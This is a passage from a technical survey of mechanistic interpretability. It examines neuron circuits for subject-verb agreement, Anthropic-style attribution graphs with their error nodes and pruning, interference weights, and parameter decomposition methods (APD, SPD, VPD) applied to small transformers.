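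Yao and colleagues score the circuit on necessity and sufficiency rather than faithfulness. Necessity is how much the model's preference for the correct verb drops when they mean-ablate the circuit. It drops 78%, from 3.48 in log probability to 0.76. To measure sufficiency, they give the circuit its values from the twin sentence while the rest of the model keeps processing the original. The preference falls to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to the −3.48 that changing the subject would produce. Including the other 114,000 or so neurons in the same layers and positions raises necessity only to 83% and sufficiency only to 88%.

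The head alone scores 67% and 68%, so these results depend mostly on the head. They also do not test whether the ten subject neurons supply the head's information, because overwriting the head's output replaces anything those neurons send through it. An earlier experiment in the same paper tests this better, because Yao and colleagues intervened only on neurons at the subject's position. At the three training checkpoints for which they give numbers, 21 to 42 neurons were enough for at least 50% on both scores.

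Yao and colleagues also tested how neurons connect to the layer-13 head. They changed a neuron's activation with and without holding its input to the head fixed, and attributed any difference in effect to the path through the head. In the final model, most of the 32 highest-ranked neurons at each position either fed into the head or read from it. Within the head, a single direction out of 256 had about the same effect as the whole head. This is a very sparse connection between early and late neurons, though they chose the circuit to represent this route. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number information. The ten subject neurons are spread over 12 layers and can influence one another through connections that the routing test does not cover.

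An untrained network cannot serve as a control for agreement circuits, because it has no preference to explain. After 512 training steps, none of the models that Yao and colleagues examined got even 2% of the sentence pairs right, so they compared checkpoints of the same model instead. Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M all learned agreement within about 2,000 of 143,000 steps, and their accuracy changed little afterwards. The number of subject neurons needed for the 50% mark generally kept falling until about halfway through training, though unevenly. In Pythia-1B it went from 42 to 21 and back to 41 between steps 8,000 and 50,000, and two of the Pythia-410M runs needed many more neurons again after spikes in their loss. Still, the trend suggests that training concentrates a skill in fewer neurons even after the skill has stopped improving.

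### Ranking the connections between neurons

Of these groups, only Arora and colleagues evaluated a graph of neurons by ranking its edges. They estimated how much of the verb preference passes directly from one neuron to another and kept the strongest edges. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness just over 0.8. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, but they count at most 500,000 candidates, so the share is at least 20%.

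The test behind this result does not cut individual connections. As Arora and colleagues describe it, they ablate a neuron once it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, and dropping an edge has no effect before then. Neurons that remain in the circuit keep all their real connections, including those the graph leaves out. The result may therefore be weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, even though a graph with a fifth of its possible edges is not sparse.

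The number of edges therefore depends largely on how the ranking distributes them. A few hundred edges could keep 200 neurons in the circuit, since each neuron needs only one edge in and one edge out. But if the strongest edges cluster around a few highly connected neurons, the circuit needs many more edges to include enough of the others. So the experiment is weak evidence that agreement needs either few or many interactions. A stricter test would remove single connections while leaving both neurons in place, as Bushnaq and colleagues did for the local interaction basis.

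### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons can also explain a chain of reasoning by asking Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier traced this kind of question with attribution graphs, which map a model's computation on a single prompt. RelP selected 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues picked 23 of them with meaningful automatically generated descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

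They then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in line with the group's label for every group except the one labelled "state", or five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed the answer from the capital to the state.

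These results are good evidence that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step in producing the answer "Austin", but weaker evidence for the whole diagram, which leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. Choosing neurons by their descriptions favours those that fit the expected explanation. The scaling experiments measured effects on the answer, so they did not test whether the "Dallas" neurons activate the "Texas" neurons.

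The descriptions are also unreliable. In a separate study of 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that almost perfectly separates sums ending in 1 from all other sums, but its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. When they searched for neurons that track the last digit of the sum, they found strong examples for all ten digits. As a check against chance findings, they ran the same search for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, which have no special role in decimal addition, and found nothing much better than chance.

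### What paired prompts leave out

The formula for a node's effect multiplies by the difference between the node's values in the two sentences. A node with the same value in both therefore has an estimated effect of zero, even if the model could not do the task without it. Suppose the preference for a plural verb is n × c, where n is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and c is 1 whenever a verb is due. Only n differs between the two sentences, so only n is included in the circuit. Setting c to zero would erase the preference, but mean ablation leaves c at 1.

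In the circuit by Marks and colleagues, the features that mark the start of a relative clause must therefore have slightly different values after singular and plural subjects. Features that responded equally to the clause in both cases would not appear in the circuit. The circuit shows how the model tells the two sentences apart and leaves out whatever processing they share.

Arora and colleagues also ranked neurons without twin sentences, by comparing each activation with zero. On the agreement benchmark, MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits, even when ablated neurons were set to zero instead of their average. In the case studies, which also used single prompts, 12 neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. Arora and colleagues excluded them by hand because they are always active and seem to provide no information specific to the task. Excluding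 them is reasonable for explaining why the answer is Austin, but it does not show that the model could work without them, and a complete wiring diagram would have to include their connections.

Agreement is also unusually simple, because the circuit only has to carry one binary distinction. This may be why a single direction in one head is almost enough. Yao and colleagues found that their circuit also works for relative clauses and for 80 sentences based on Wikipedia text. On the Wikipedia sentences, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency was 82%. It failed when they put an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Marks and colleagues automatically generated circuits for thousands of other behaviours, such as continuing a numbered list, but they describe evaluating these circuits as an open problem. Some of the behaviours combined several mechanisms, so their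 circuits may be harder to summarise than the one for agreement.

### Units, ranking methods and circuit size

The circuits for agreement range from 19 nodes to about 1,500, but the numbers measure different things:

| Model | Unit | Ranking method | Nodes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SAE features and error terms | integrated gradients | under 100 | most of the preference |
| Pythia-70M | coordinates of outputs and residual stream | integrated gradients | about 1,500 | half of the preference |
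| Pythia-70M | coordinates of outputs and residual stream | RelP | about 1,500 | half of the preference |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MLP activations | RelP | about 200 | faithfulness near 1, attention intact |
| Pythia-1B | MLP activations and one head | RelP and manual selection | 19 | sufficiency 83%, rest of model intact |

Later results cast doubt on what the comparison with neurons in Pythia-70M originally seemed to show, that SAEs expose a sparse structure that is not visible in the model's own units. Much of the apparent density of the neuron circuits came from using output coordinates as the baseline. A few neurons can also control the verb without a learned dictionary or an error term, which weakens the case for attributing the small SAE circuits to the dictionaries.

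It is less clear whether neurons are equally good units for other tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and added a small trained linear correction. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. Neurons did much worse on rare, specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the unit that best detected the phrase and checked whether its strongest activation fell on that phrase. It did for 76% of the phrases with transcoder features and for almost none with neurons. Neurons may suit grammatical number especially well because it is a common and general concept. On a task that depends on recognising a particular phrase, a circuit of neurons could be much larger than a circuit of dictionary features.

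## Attribution graphs and what their error nodes and pruned edges hide

An attribution graph traces how a model arrived at one next token on a single prompt, such as "Austin" for the capital of the state containing Dallas, whereas the circuits in the previous section describe a task averaged over many sentences. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented the method, developed at Anthropic, and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Its diagrams of a few labelled boxes joined by arrows resemble the readable wiring diagram that sparse interactions would make possible, but each is what is left after pruning a graph that can have millions of edges. Part of the computation also enters the graph through error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

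### Features that write to many layers

The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate output direction for each. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, the features aˡ and the imitated MLP output ŷˡ are

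aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc,l · xˡ)
ŷˡ = Σ W_dec,k→l · aᵏ, summed over all layers k ≤ l

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error over all layers plus a penalty on active features.

The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token, and an error of 21.7%.

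Ameisen and colleagues first replaced the MLPs entirely with these features, while attention ran as usual. In the research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about 50% of prompts. They chose prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which excludes the easiest tokens. Even so, the features alone are clearly not an adequate substitute for the MLPs.

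### How error nodes make the graph exact

The graph therefore describes a corrected version of the model, built separately for each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues add back, as a constant, the part of each MLP output that the transcoder missed, and they fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. On that prompt, the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, and its only nonlinearities are the feature thresholds.

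Before the threshold, the value h of a feature t is then, apart from constant biases, a sum of edges:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)
h(t) = Σ A(s→t), summed over all sources s

Here a(s) is the activation of the source, and w(s→t) is the total weight of all linear routes from the source to the target, both along the residual stream and through the fixed attention heads. A source with activation 4 and weight 0.5 has an edge of 2. If a token embedding also adds 0.7, another feature subtracts 0.6 and an error node adds 0.4, then the target's value is 2.5.

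This exactness doesn't measure the quality of the dictionary. A transcoder without any features would also give an exact graph, in which error nodes supplied the MLPs' entire output. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to it stops there. In one case, Haiku refused a scrambled request to write malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

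### Scoring the share of error nodes

To measure how much of the output depends on error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the incoming edges of each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. With the rescaled edges in a matrix A, the sum over paths of every length is

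B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. Higher is better for both scores, unlike the circuit completeness measure in earlier sections.

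Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from feature B, B gets 90% from feature A, and A gets 90% from a token. Error nodes supply the other 10% at each step. The completeness score is 0.9 because 90% of each node's input is explained. The replacement score is 0.73 because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 of the influence on the output traces back to the token. With ten such steps, the replacement score would fall to 0.35, while the completeness score would still be 0.9.

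For a prompt that the research model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence started in error nodes. Using a separate ordinary transcoder for each layer gave almost the same completeness score (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37.

Most of this gain probably comes from shorter paths. On a different prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. The measured scores are close to what these lengths would give if each step kept nearly the same share of the influence in both cases. Keeping 80% per step leaves 0.60 of the influence after 2.3 steps, and keeping 78% leaves 0.40 after 3.7 steps.

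Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may skip steps the model takes. When the research model had to name the country Copenhagen is in, the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph replaced them with features in layer 1. In the per-layer graph, Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph cannot show this reinforcement, so if it also happens in the model itself, the cross-layer graph has too few edges.

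Later transcoders for small open models score higher. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports completeness scores of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, so about a fifth of the influence still starts in error nodes. These scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's because the models and prompts differ.

A completeness score of 0.95 also seems high for transcoders that explain only 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs. One reason may be that token embeddings count as explained input, even though no transcoder has to reconstruct them. Taking absolute values can also make errors look less important. Suppose a feature receives +10 and −9 from two other features and +1 from an error node. The error contributes half of the feature's value of 2, but counts as only 5% of the absolute input.

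The replacement score can also get worse while the transcoders get better at reproducing the model's output. For a Neuronpedia survey of attribution graph research, several groups retrained GPT-2 transcoders to match the model's predictions with all MLPs replaced and no error nodes. The KL divergence from the model's predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. The score therefore cannot substitute for a test of what the features do by themselves.

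### Pruning removes nodes more than it thins connections

With about 100 active features per token, a prompt of 20 tokens has about 2,000 feature nodes and up to two million pairs that could interact. Almost none of the weights between them are exactly zero, so the graph starts out dense. Ameisen and colleagues first keep the most influential nodes, which together account for 80% of the influence on the output. They then keep the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically reduces the nodes by a factor of 10 and the edges by a factor of 500, leaving hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

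Most of the reduction in edges comes from dropping nodes. If edges were spread evenly, removing nine out of ten nodes would remove 99% of edges, a 100-fold reduction. Pruning edges between the surviving nodes would then contribute only another factor of about five to the 500-fold total.

Pruning also lowers a graph's completeness score, because pruned nodes count as errors. For a made-up acronym, a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58, one with 55 nodes (the default) scored 0.70, one with 137 scored 0.83, and one with 236 scored 0.87. The diagrams in the paper are smaller still, because Ameisen and colleagues selected the interesting nodes by hand and merged similar ones. They chose not to score these diagrams, which often omit necessary but "boring" nodes, such as features that detect a maths problem.

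In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) counted nodes and edges at each stage in FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generating transformer that processes image patches and prompt words in two parallel streams. They traced 86 features, 51 in the image stream and 35 in the text stream, and merged nodes for the same feature at different positions before pruning. The table gives medians.

| Stage | Image: nodes | Image: edges | Text: nodes | Text: edges |
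|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions separate | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 |
| Positions merged | 900 | 272,805 | 1,010 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 | 493 | 61,240 |

A graph of 310 nodes without loops has at most about 48,000 edges, so 16,297 edges are 34% of the maximum. For text features, the share is 50%. Before pruning, the shares were 67% and 83%, respectively. The true shares are higher because nodes in the same layer cannot connect, which lowers the maximum. Pruning leaves far fewer nodes, but each remaining node still has about 50 to 120 edges on average.

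The number of nodes also depends on how long the algorithm runs, so it is not a fixed property of the image generator. Mazur and colleagues trace back from one feature at a time, up to a limit. When they raised the limit from 500 features to 1,500 on a set of 30 targets, the average pruned graph grew from 317 nodes to 652. The larger graphs were only slightly more accurate, with the rank correlation between their edges and the measured effects of ablation rising from 0.658 to 0.691.

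Concentrated influence does not by itself show that the model is sparse. In the language model graphs, about 10% of the nodes cover 80% of the influence, whereas it would take 44% if influence followed an exponential distribution. But influence is a sum of products along paths, and products of random numbers are naturally very uneven, so an untrained network might have similarly concentrated influence. None of these studies reports the same measurement on an untrained network.

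### What interventions confirm

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how later features changed. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a low influence and a large effect, or the reverse.

Some of this agreement is automatic. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions, so the same linear weights that define an edge also determine one feature's direct effect on another. The experiment does test indirect effects. If feature A excites B, and B excites C, suppressing A will almost certainly lower B but might not lower C.

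A stricter test compared how the corrected model and the original respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40% of the squared size of the change. Even with the best rescaling, a cosine of 0.8 leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared change unexplained, so most of the error is in the direction of the change. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did not solve the problem, and they had worse errors in the size of the change.

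The interventions behind the published diagrams are a less strict test. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, often by reversing their sign, and chose the range of layers where this had the largest effect. When Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added two numbers ending in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. There is convincing evidence that the model handles the last digit separately from the rough size of the sum, but the graph does not predict the exact result.

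Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested a path through intermediate features more directly. They asked Qwen-3 models to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where choosing "an" over "a" requires anticipating "accountant". The graphs contained accountant features that activated features for saying "a" or "an". Ablating the accountant features made the 14-billion-parameter model less likely to say "an". The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that the accountant features could only affect the output directly. This is good evidence for the intermediate step, although only a small share of the total influence went through the accountant features.

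Researchers disagree about how much the gaps matter. In the Neuronpedia survey, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argue that existing tools are imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions, and that the field should use them more. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report in the same survey that several groups have reproduced many of the original findings in smaller models, but that there are often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. Nanda and Lindsey also list simpler ways to generate hypotheses, including linear probes and observing the model's behaviour on well-chosen prompts. A partial graph can suggest a hypothesis that other experiments then confirm, but testing whether a whole network is sparsely wired requires accounting for what the graph leaves out.

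### Connections read from the weights alone

An attribution graph covers one prompt, and the next prompt may use different features. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) measured this for Llama-3.2-1B in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, using 2,000 prompts with a common pattern in which the model has to name the person who receives something. They kept 100 feature occurrences per prompt, each being one feature at one token position, and found about 4,400 different features across all the prompts. The total would be at most 100 if every prompt used the same features, and could reach 200,000 if no two prompts shared any. Some of the variety is unavoidable because the prompts contain different names and some features respond to a single name.

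One could make a single diagram for all inputs by reading the connections from the weights. For a direct path along the residual stream, the connection is the virtual weight V(s→t), which does not depend on the prompt, unlike an edge in an attribution graph. The calculation is the same as for jacobcd52's sparse transcoders, except that one first sums the source's output directions for all layers before the target's.

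Millions of features share a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so their directions overlap. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Among ten million random directions, the largest overlap with a given feature would be about 0.08, five times the typical value, even though none of them is meaningfully connected to it. Researchers at Anthropic call the accidental connections that result interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider them a central obstacle to describing a model in a way that holds for all inputs, and write that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid them.

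Ameisen and colleagues looked for signs of interference in their research model by taking 1,000 features and checking whether each was ever active on the same token as the features it connects to. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, many joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Such connections probably never affect the model's output, though they may matter on rarer text.

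Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes many of these cases. The formula that Ameisen and colleagues prefer is

V(s→t) × mean of a(s)·a(t) / mean of a(t)

For a feature that promotes the names of games, this ranking put more related features near the top. But it changes the order of real connections, because a tiny weight gets a high rank if its two features are often active together. Inhibition is a worse problem, because if one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together and the formula gives their connection a value of zero. Restricting the analysis to a narrow task works better. Among the features active on two-digit addition, most connections in Haiku made sense. For example, a feature for adding digits 6 and 9 connected to features for sums ending in 5.

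*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), a later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, estimates how much each weight in a trained transformer affects the function the model computes. These estimates are enough to identify some of the interference weights. For a subset of the weights, the note also measures how the loss changes when each one is ablated alone. If ablating a weight lowers the loss, that weight was making the model's predictions worse overall, as one would expect from interference.

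### Three readings of the dense tail

Pruning separates a core of the strongest nodes and edges from a tail of many weak ones. If the tail is noise, removing it should make little difference, because weak contributions with random signs largely cancel. For example, 1,000 edges of strength 0.01 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.3 if their signs are random. If the tail is interference, its edges affect the output only as a side effect of storing many features in few dimensions, and the model would predict just as well or better without them. If the tail is distributed computation, its many weak parts together do something useful, and a description that omits them is incomplete.

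Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on the noise reading. A typical prompt had 4,188 active feature occurrences in Llama-3.2-1B and 5,190 in Gemma-2-2B. When Chen and colleagues changed them one at a time, only about 255 (6%) in Llama and 185 (4%) in Gemma had any effect. They attribute this to redundancy, in which other features compensate for the change. Some features may also have the same value in both paired prompts, which hides their effect here as it does in the agreement circuits.

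They then kept only the highest-ranked occurrences and measured how well the model still performed. The table shows the results of their best ranking method for small circuits. This method also considers how features act in combination.

| Feature occurrences kept | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, faithfulness | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, KL divergence | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
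| Gemma-2-2B, faithfulness | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-2-2B, KL divergence | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

In Llama, faithfulness rises from 0.58 to 0.76 between 400 and 800 occurrences. If only the 255 occurrences with an individual effect mattered, it would level off soon after 255. At least 545 of the 800 have no measurable effect on their own, so many of them must matter in combination. For this task, the tail cannot be only noise, at least within the top fifth of the active features.

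Chen and colleagues also found that it took about 4,000 randomly chosen occurrences to match the KL divergence of their best 100. They take this as evidence that a tiny core performs the relevant computation. The comparison shows that their ranking is much better than chance, but the best 100 recover only 35% of the preference in Llama and 40% in Gemma, so matching them is a low standard.

Interference is harder to rule out. Attribution graphs avoid its most obvious form, because two features that are never active together cannot share an edge. Features that are active on the same prompt can overlap by accident, though, and the resulting edge still counts towards the exact sum. KL divergence cannot separate this interference from useful computation, because it also penalises changes that improve the output. Faithfulness is more informative because it measures the preference for the right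 name, and accidental connections should push towards the wrong name about as often as the right one. The steady rise in average faithfulness therefore suggests that much of the tail is useful. But scores vary widely between prompts, and the evidence on faithfulness comes from one task in two small models.

A computation may also look distributed because the dictionary has divided one unit into many, as it did with the word "of" in Pythia-70M. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger dictionaries had even more specific features. On the word "Digital" in one of the acronym prompts, three features for different spellings and contexts had positive edges to the same later features.

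The Neuronpedia survey describes a related problem. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by combining angles, but attribution graphs of addition instead contain many features for particular pairs of digits. If the model uses the helix, the graph shows a simple operation in a few dimensions as a large table with many edges. Real distributed computation and a poor choice of features can thus produce the same tail. To tell them apart, one would have to merge the related features and test whether the smaller graph still reproduces the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues merged features for their diagrams but did not run this test.

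The tail in the image generator is also hard to interpret. Pruning raised the average discrepancy between a feature's value and the sum of its inputs from 7.9% to 12.4% in the image stream and from 5.1% to 9.1% in the text stream. These small increases are compatible with noise that cancels out. But Mazur and colleagues found that influence was spread more evenly over features in the text stream, which is why its graphs stayed larger. The same threshold can therefore leave graphs of very different sizes within one model.

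### Attention patterns and inactive features

The method fixes the attention weights, so it records what information moves between tokens but not why the model moved it. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Language models have attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The attribution graph for Haiku shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but not that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt".

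For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connects the letter B in the prompt to the answer B but omits the step of recognising 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark the correct option and confirmed by intervention that they matter. The graph had not connected these features to the answer. Like the graph, their standard interventions hold attention fixed, so they would not reveal such an omission.

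Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mechanism in rhyming couplets. Near the end of the second line, Qwen-3 models activate features that represent the approaching line end. These features make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it retrieves the rhyme. The graph can contain an edge from the rhyme features in the first line to those in the second, but it has no edge for the line-end features' effect on attention, which Hanna and Ameisen had to establish with separate interventions.

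Counting these missing dependencies could make the graphs much denser. How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on the content of both positions, so it is natural to explain attention with pairs of features, one at each position. If each position has 100 active features, there are up to 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of tokens. In July 2025, the Transformer Circuits Thread published a method that explains attention patterns through these feature interactions and adds them to attribution graphs. Draye and colleagues still held attention patterns fixed in their 2026 software and listed this extension as future work.

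The graphs also leave out features that are inactive on the prompt, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are inactive, so the graph omits them and the edges that suppress them. Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", but they have no general way to find such features among the tens of millions that are inactive on a given prompt.

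## Splitting the weights of a four-layer language model into sparsely used parts

Parameter decomposition avoids the error nodes of attribution graphs by splitting the network's own weight matrices into pieces that add up to the originals. It aims to find pieces so that only a few matter on any one input. Three versions of the method have appeared since January 2025. The latest, VPD, covers all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model, and about 2% of the pieces matter for an average token. Evidence on whether the pieces also interact sparsely is limited.

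### Rank-one pieces of a weight matrix

The pieces in the newer versions are rank-one matrices, or subcomponents. Each is the product of a column vector U and a row vector Vᵀ. Applied to an activation vector x, it gives U(Vᵀx), which is the direction U multiplied by how far x extends along V. The full matrix is approximately the sum of its subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

A singular value decomposition is also a sum of this kind, but it cannot have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. Parameter decomposition has no such limit, which matters when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. For example, a toy network can store five features in two dimensions using a matrix W with two rows and five columns, one for each feature. The singular value decomposition of W has two terms, and almost every input needs both. Splitting W by column instead gives five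 rank-one pieces. If only the third feature is active, the other four pieces multiply zeros, so removing them changes nothing. The local interaction basis is limited to two directions here, so it could not have found the five pieces.

Braun and colleagues had another reason to start from the weights. Training a dictionary rewards sparse activation, but they saw no reason to expect this to make the connections between its features sparse too.

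### Attribution-based decomposition

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses larger components than the later versions, since each can span every matrix in the network. Training has three goals: the components should add up to the original weights, few should be necessary on any input, and each should have low rank and occupy few layers. For each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributes to the output. It keeps the components with the highest estimates, an average of k per input, and trains their sum to reproduce the original output.

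Braun and colleagues tested APD on three kinds of toy network. The first stored features in superposition, as in the example above. The second had to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions had to share neurons. The third did the same task with its 50 neurons split between two layers. In the superposition networks, APD recovered the columns' directions almost perfectly, with cosine similarities above 0.995, but made the columns 6–11% too short. In the other two kinds, it found a component for each function, though some components also contained part of a second function.

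These results took extensive tuning. APD works only if k is close to the true number of components in use, which nobody would know in advance for a real network. Gradient-based estimates of what would happen if a component were absent can also be wrong. Since each component has as many parameters as the whole network, the memory required could grow with the square of the network's size.

APD also seems to have produced a plausible but wrong answer. In the network with 100 functions, it split the MLP's output matrix into 100 components, roughly one for each function. The next version of the method instead found a single rank-50 block that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of k. They had been unsure which answer to expect even for a toy network trained on a task they designed,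 and such an error would be much harder to notice in a language model.

### Causal importance and random masks

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaces APD's large components with rank-one subcomponents and APD's gradient estimates with a learned causal importance, g. For each subcomponent and input, a small auxiliary network predicts g, which ranges from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that removing part or all of the subcomponent should not change the output, and a value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay at full strength.

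During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.2, the mask can take any value from 0.2 to 1. One part of the loss penalises any difference between the outputs of the masked and original networks, and another penalises large values of g. The auxiliary network therefore has to give a low g wherever removal is harmless and a high g wherever it does damage.

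A decomposition could pass a simpler test, in which all the unimportant subcomponents are removed at once, without describing the network. For every training input, one could invent a subcomponent that produces the right output on that input, and label it important only there. One more subcomponent, labelled unimportant everywhere, could make the sum match the original weights. This lookup table would pass the simpler test, but random masks leave many of the invented subcomponents partly switched on, which ruins the output. For the same reason, splitting a subcomponent into several narrow near-duplicates gives no advantage.

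SPD solved all of APD's toy problems with less tuning. In the superposition networks, the recovered columns had almost exactly the right length. Bushnaq and colleagues also used SPD to solve two problems on which APD had failed or struggled: the 100-function task extended to 102 functions and three layers, and the superposition network with an identity matrix inserted in the middle. For a two-dimensional identity matrix, SPD used exactly two subcomponents, although more were available, whereas a transcoder could keep dividing such a linear map into ever narrower features.

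SPD's results depended on the strength of the penalty on g. When the penalty was too weak, several subcomponents became important for the same function, and when it was too strong, the single block in the output matrix split into about 100 pieces. Later work on VPD traced most of this splitting to masks that could become slightly negative. Results for the two- and three-layer networks also depended on the random starting point.

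*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. The transformer received a random sequence in which a special token appeared twice, the second time at the end, and had to output the token that followed the first appearance. In the first layer, the token after the special token receives the information that it follows the special token. In the second layer, the final token attends to that token and copies its identity.

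SPD needed only one subcomponent for each of five of the six matrices it decomposed. The second layer's value matrix, which carries the copied token's identity, needed 11, of which about five were active at a time. This fits the task, since that matrix has to distinguish 128 possible tokens while the others mostly have to mark a position. The decomposed network closely matched the original's output but not its first-layer attention pattern (KL divergence 0.385). Much of that pattern probably has no effect on the final token.

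Christensen and Smith also tried SPD on GPT-2 small, using only the sentences "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Removing their directions from the original model made it much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on other facts. GPT-2 could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

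This is good evidence that the directions matter for these facts, but we can learn little about the rest of the model from a decomposition based on two sentences. Such a decomposition also leaves most of the weights unused, and training can write new computations into them. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by decomposing only a random subset of the layers at each training step.

### Adversarial masks

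*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and collaborators, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in April 2026. They applied it to a transformer with four layers, a 768-dimensional residual stream and 3,072 neurons per MLP. VPD splits all 24 of the model's attention and MLP matrices, but not its token embeddings.

The main change concerns the masks. Random masks test typical combinations of removals, so a decomposition can do well on average even if some combinations wreck the output. VPD adds an adversary, which adjusts r by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. It can weaken only subcomponents whose importance is below 1. The full loss has five terms:

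| Term | What it penalises | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under the adversary's masks | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | the same divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | the sum of gᵖ · log₂(1 + the subcomponent's total gᵖ in the batch) | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | the squared difference between each matrix and the sum of its subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

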